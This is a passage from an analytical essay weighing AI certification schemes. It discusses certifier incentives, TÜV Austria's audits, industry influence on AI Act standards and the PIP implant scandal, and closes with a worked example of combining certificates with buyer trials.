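Michael Weberberger, TRUSTIFAI's managing director, argues in the APA-OTS press release that companies do not need to wait for finished standards because the necessary tests already exist. There is some commercial demand for such tests. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Weberberger and BSI both sell certification, however, and people who say they want a certificate may not pay for a rigorous one.

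A better argument for certification is that it rewards careful work customers can't see, such as keeping test data separate from training data. But developers choose and pay their certifiers, so the least thorough certifiers may get the most business. Publishing failed assessments as well as successful ones would help, although developers would probably resist it.

Certifiers also learn what to check by doing audits. The faults that TÜV Austria's auditors found gave them a concrete list of things to check, and the company has extended its requirements since 2021. This is a good reason to run trials and publish the lessons, though it doesn't justify promising the first customers more than the tests can support.

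The main objection is that the measurements are immature. This is true for attacks, as the broken defences in earlier sections show. The objection is much weaker for ordinary accuracy, because statisticians have known for decades how to test a random sample. Nessler and colleagues argue that an assessment without such tests creates a "false illusion of trust". They treat protection against attacks as important but secondary. That order suits a system that detects scratches on metal parts, because nobody is trying to fool it, but not a luggage scanner, which smugglers may try to deceive.

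Critics also worry that industry will shape the rules for its own benefit. TRUSTIFAI advertises that experts from its circle sit on the committees writing the AI Act's standards. Their experience is valuable, and committees without testing companies might write requirements that nobody can test. But TRUSTIFAI gains if the standards resemble the tests it already sells. The transparency requested by the Ombudsman would help a little, but paying independent experts to take part would probably help more.

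False confidence may be the most serious danger of certification, and it has a precedent in medicine. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland (a different company from TÜV Austria) was certifying its quality management. The inspectors announced all eight of their visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance and never had the implants examined. The EU later required unannounced inspections of device makers, which shows that certification can improve after a failure, but the change came after women had already been harmed.

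A weak certificate can still be useful if buyers know how weak it is. Suppose 20% of the systems on the market are unfit, and a certifier passes 95% of the fit ones and half of the unfit ones. About 12% of certified systems are unfit. Now suppose a buyer ignores certificates and runs a trial that rejects 70% of unfit systems and no fit ones. That buyer has about a 7% chance of ending up with an unfit system. If a certificate persuades the buyer to skip the trial, the risk rises to 12%. Using both would lower it to about 4%, if the certifier and the buyer don't tend to miss the same faults.
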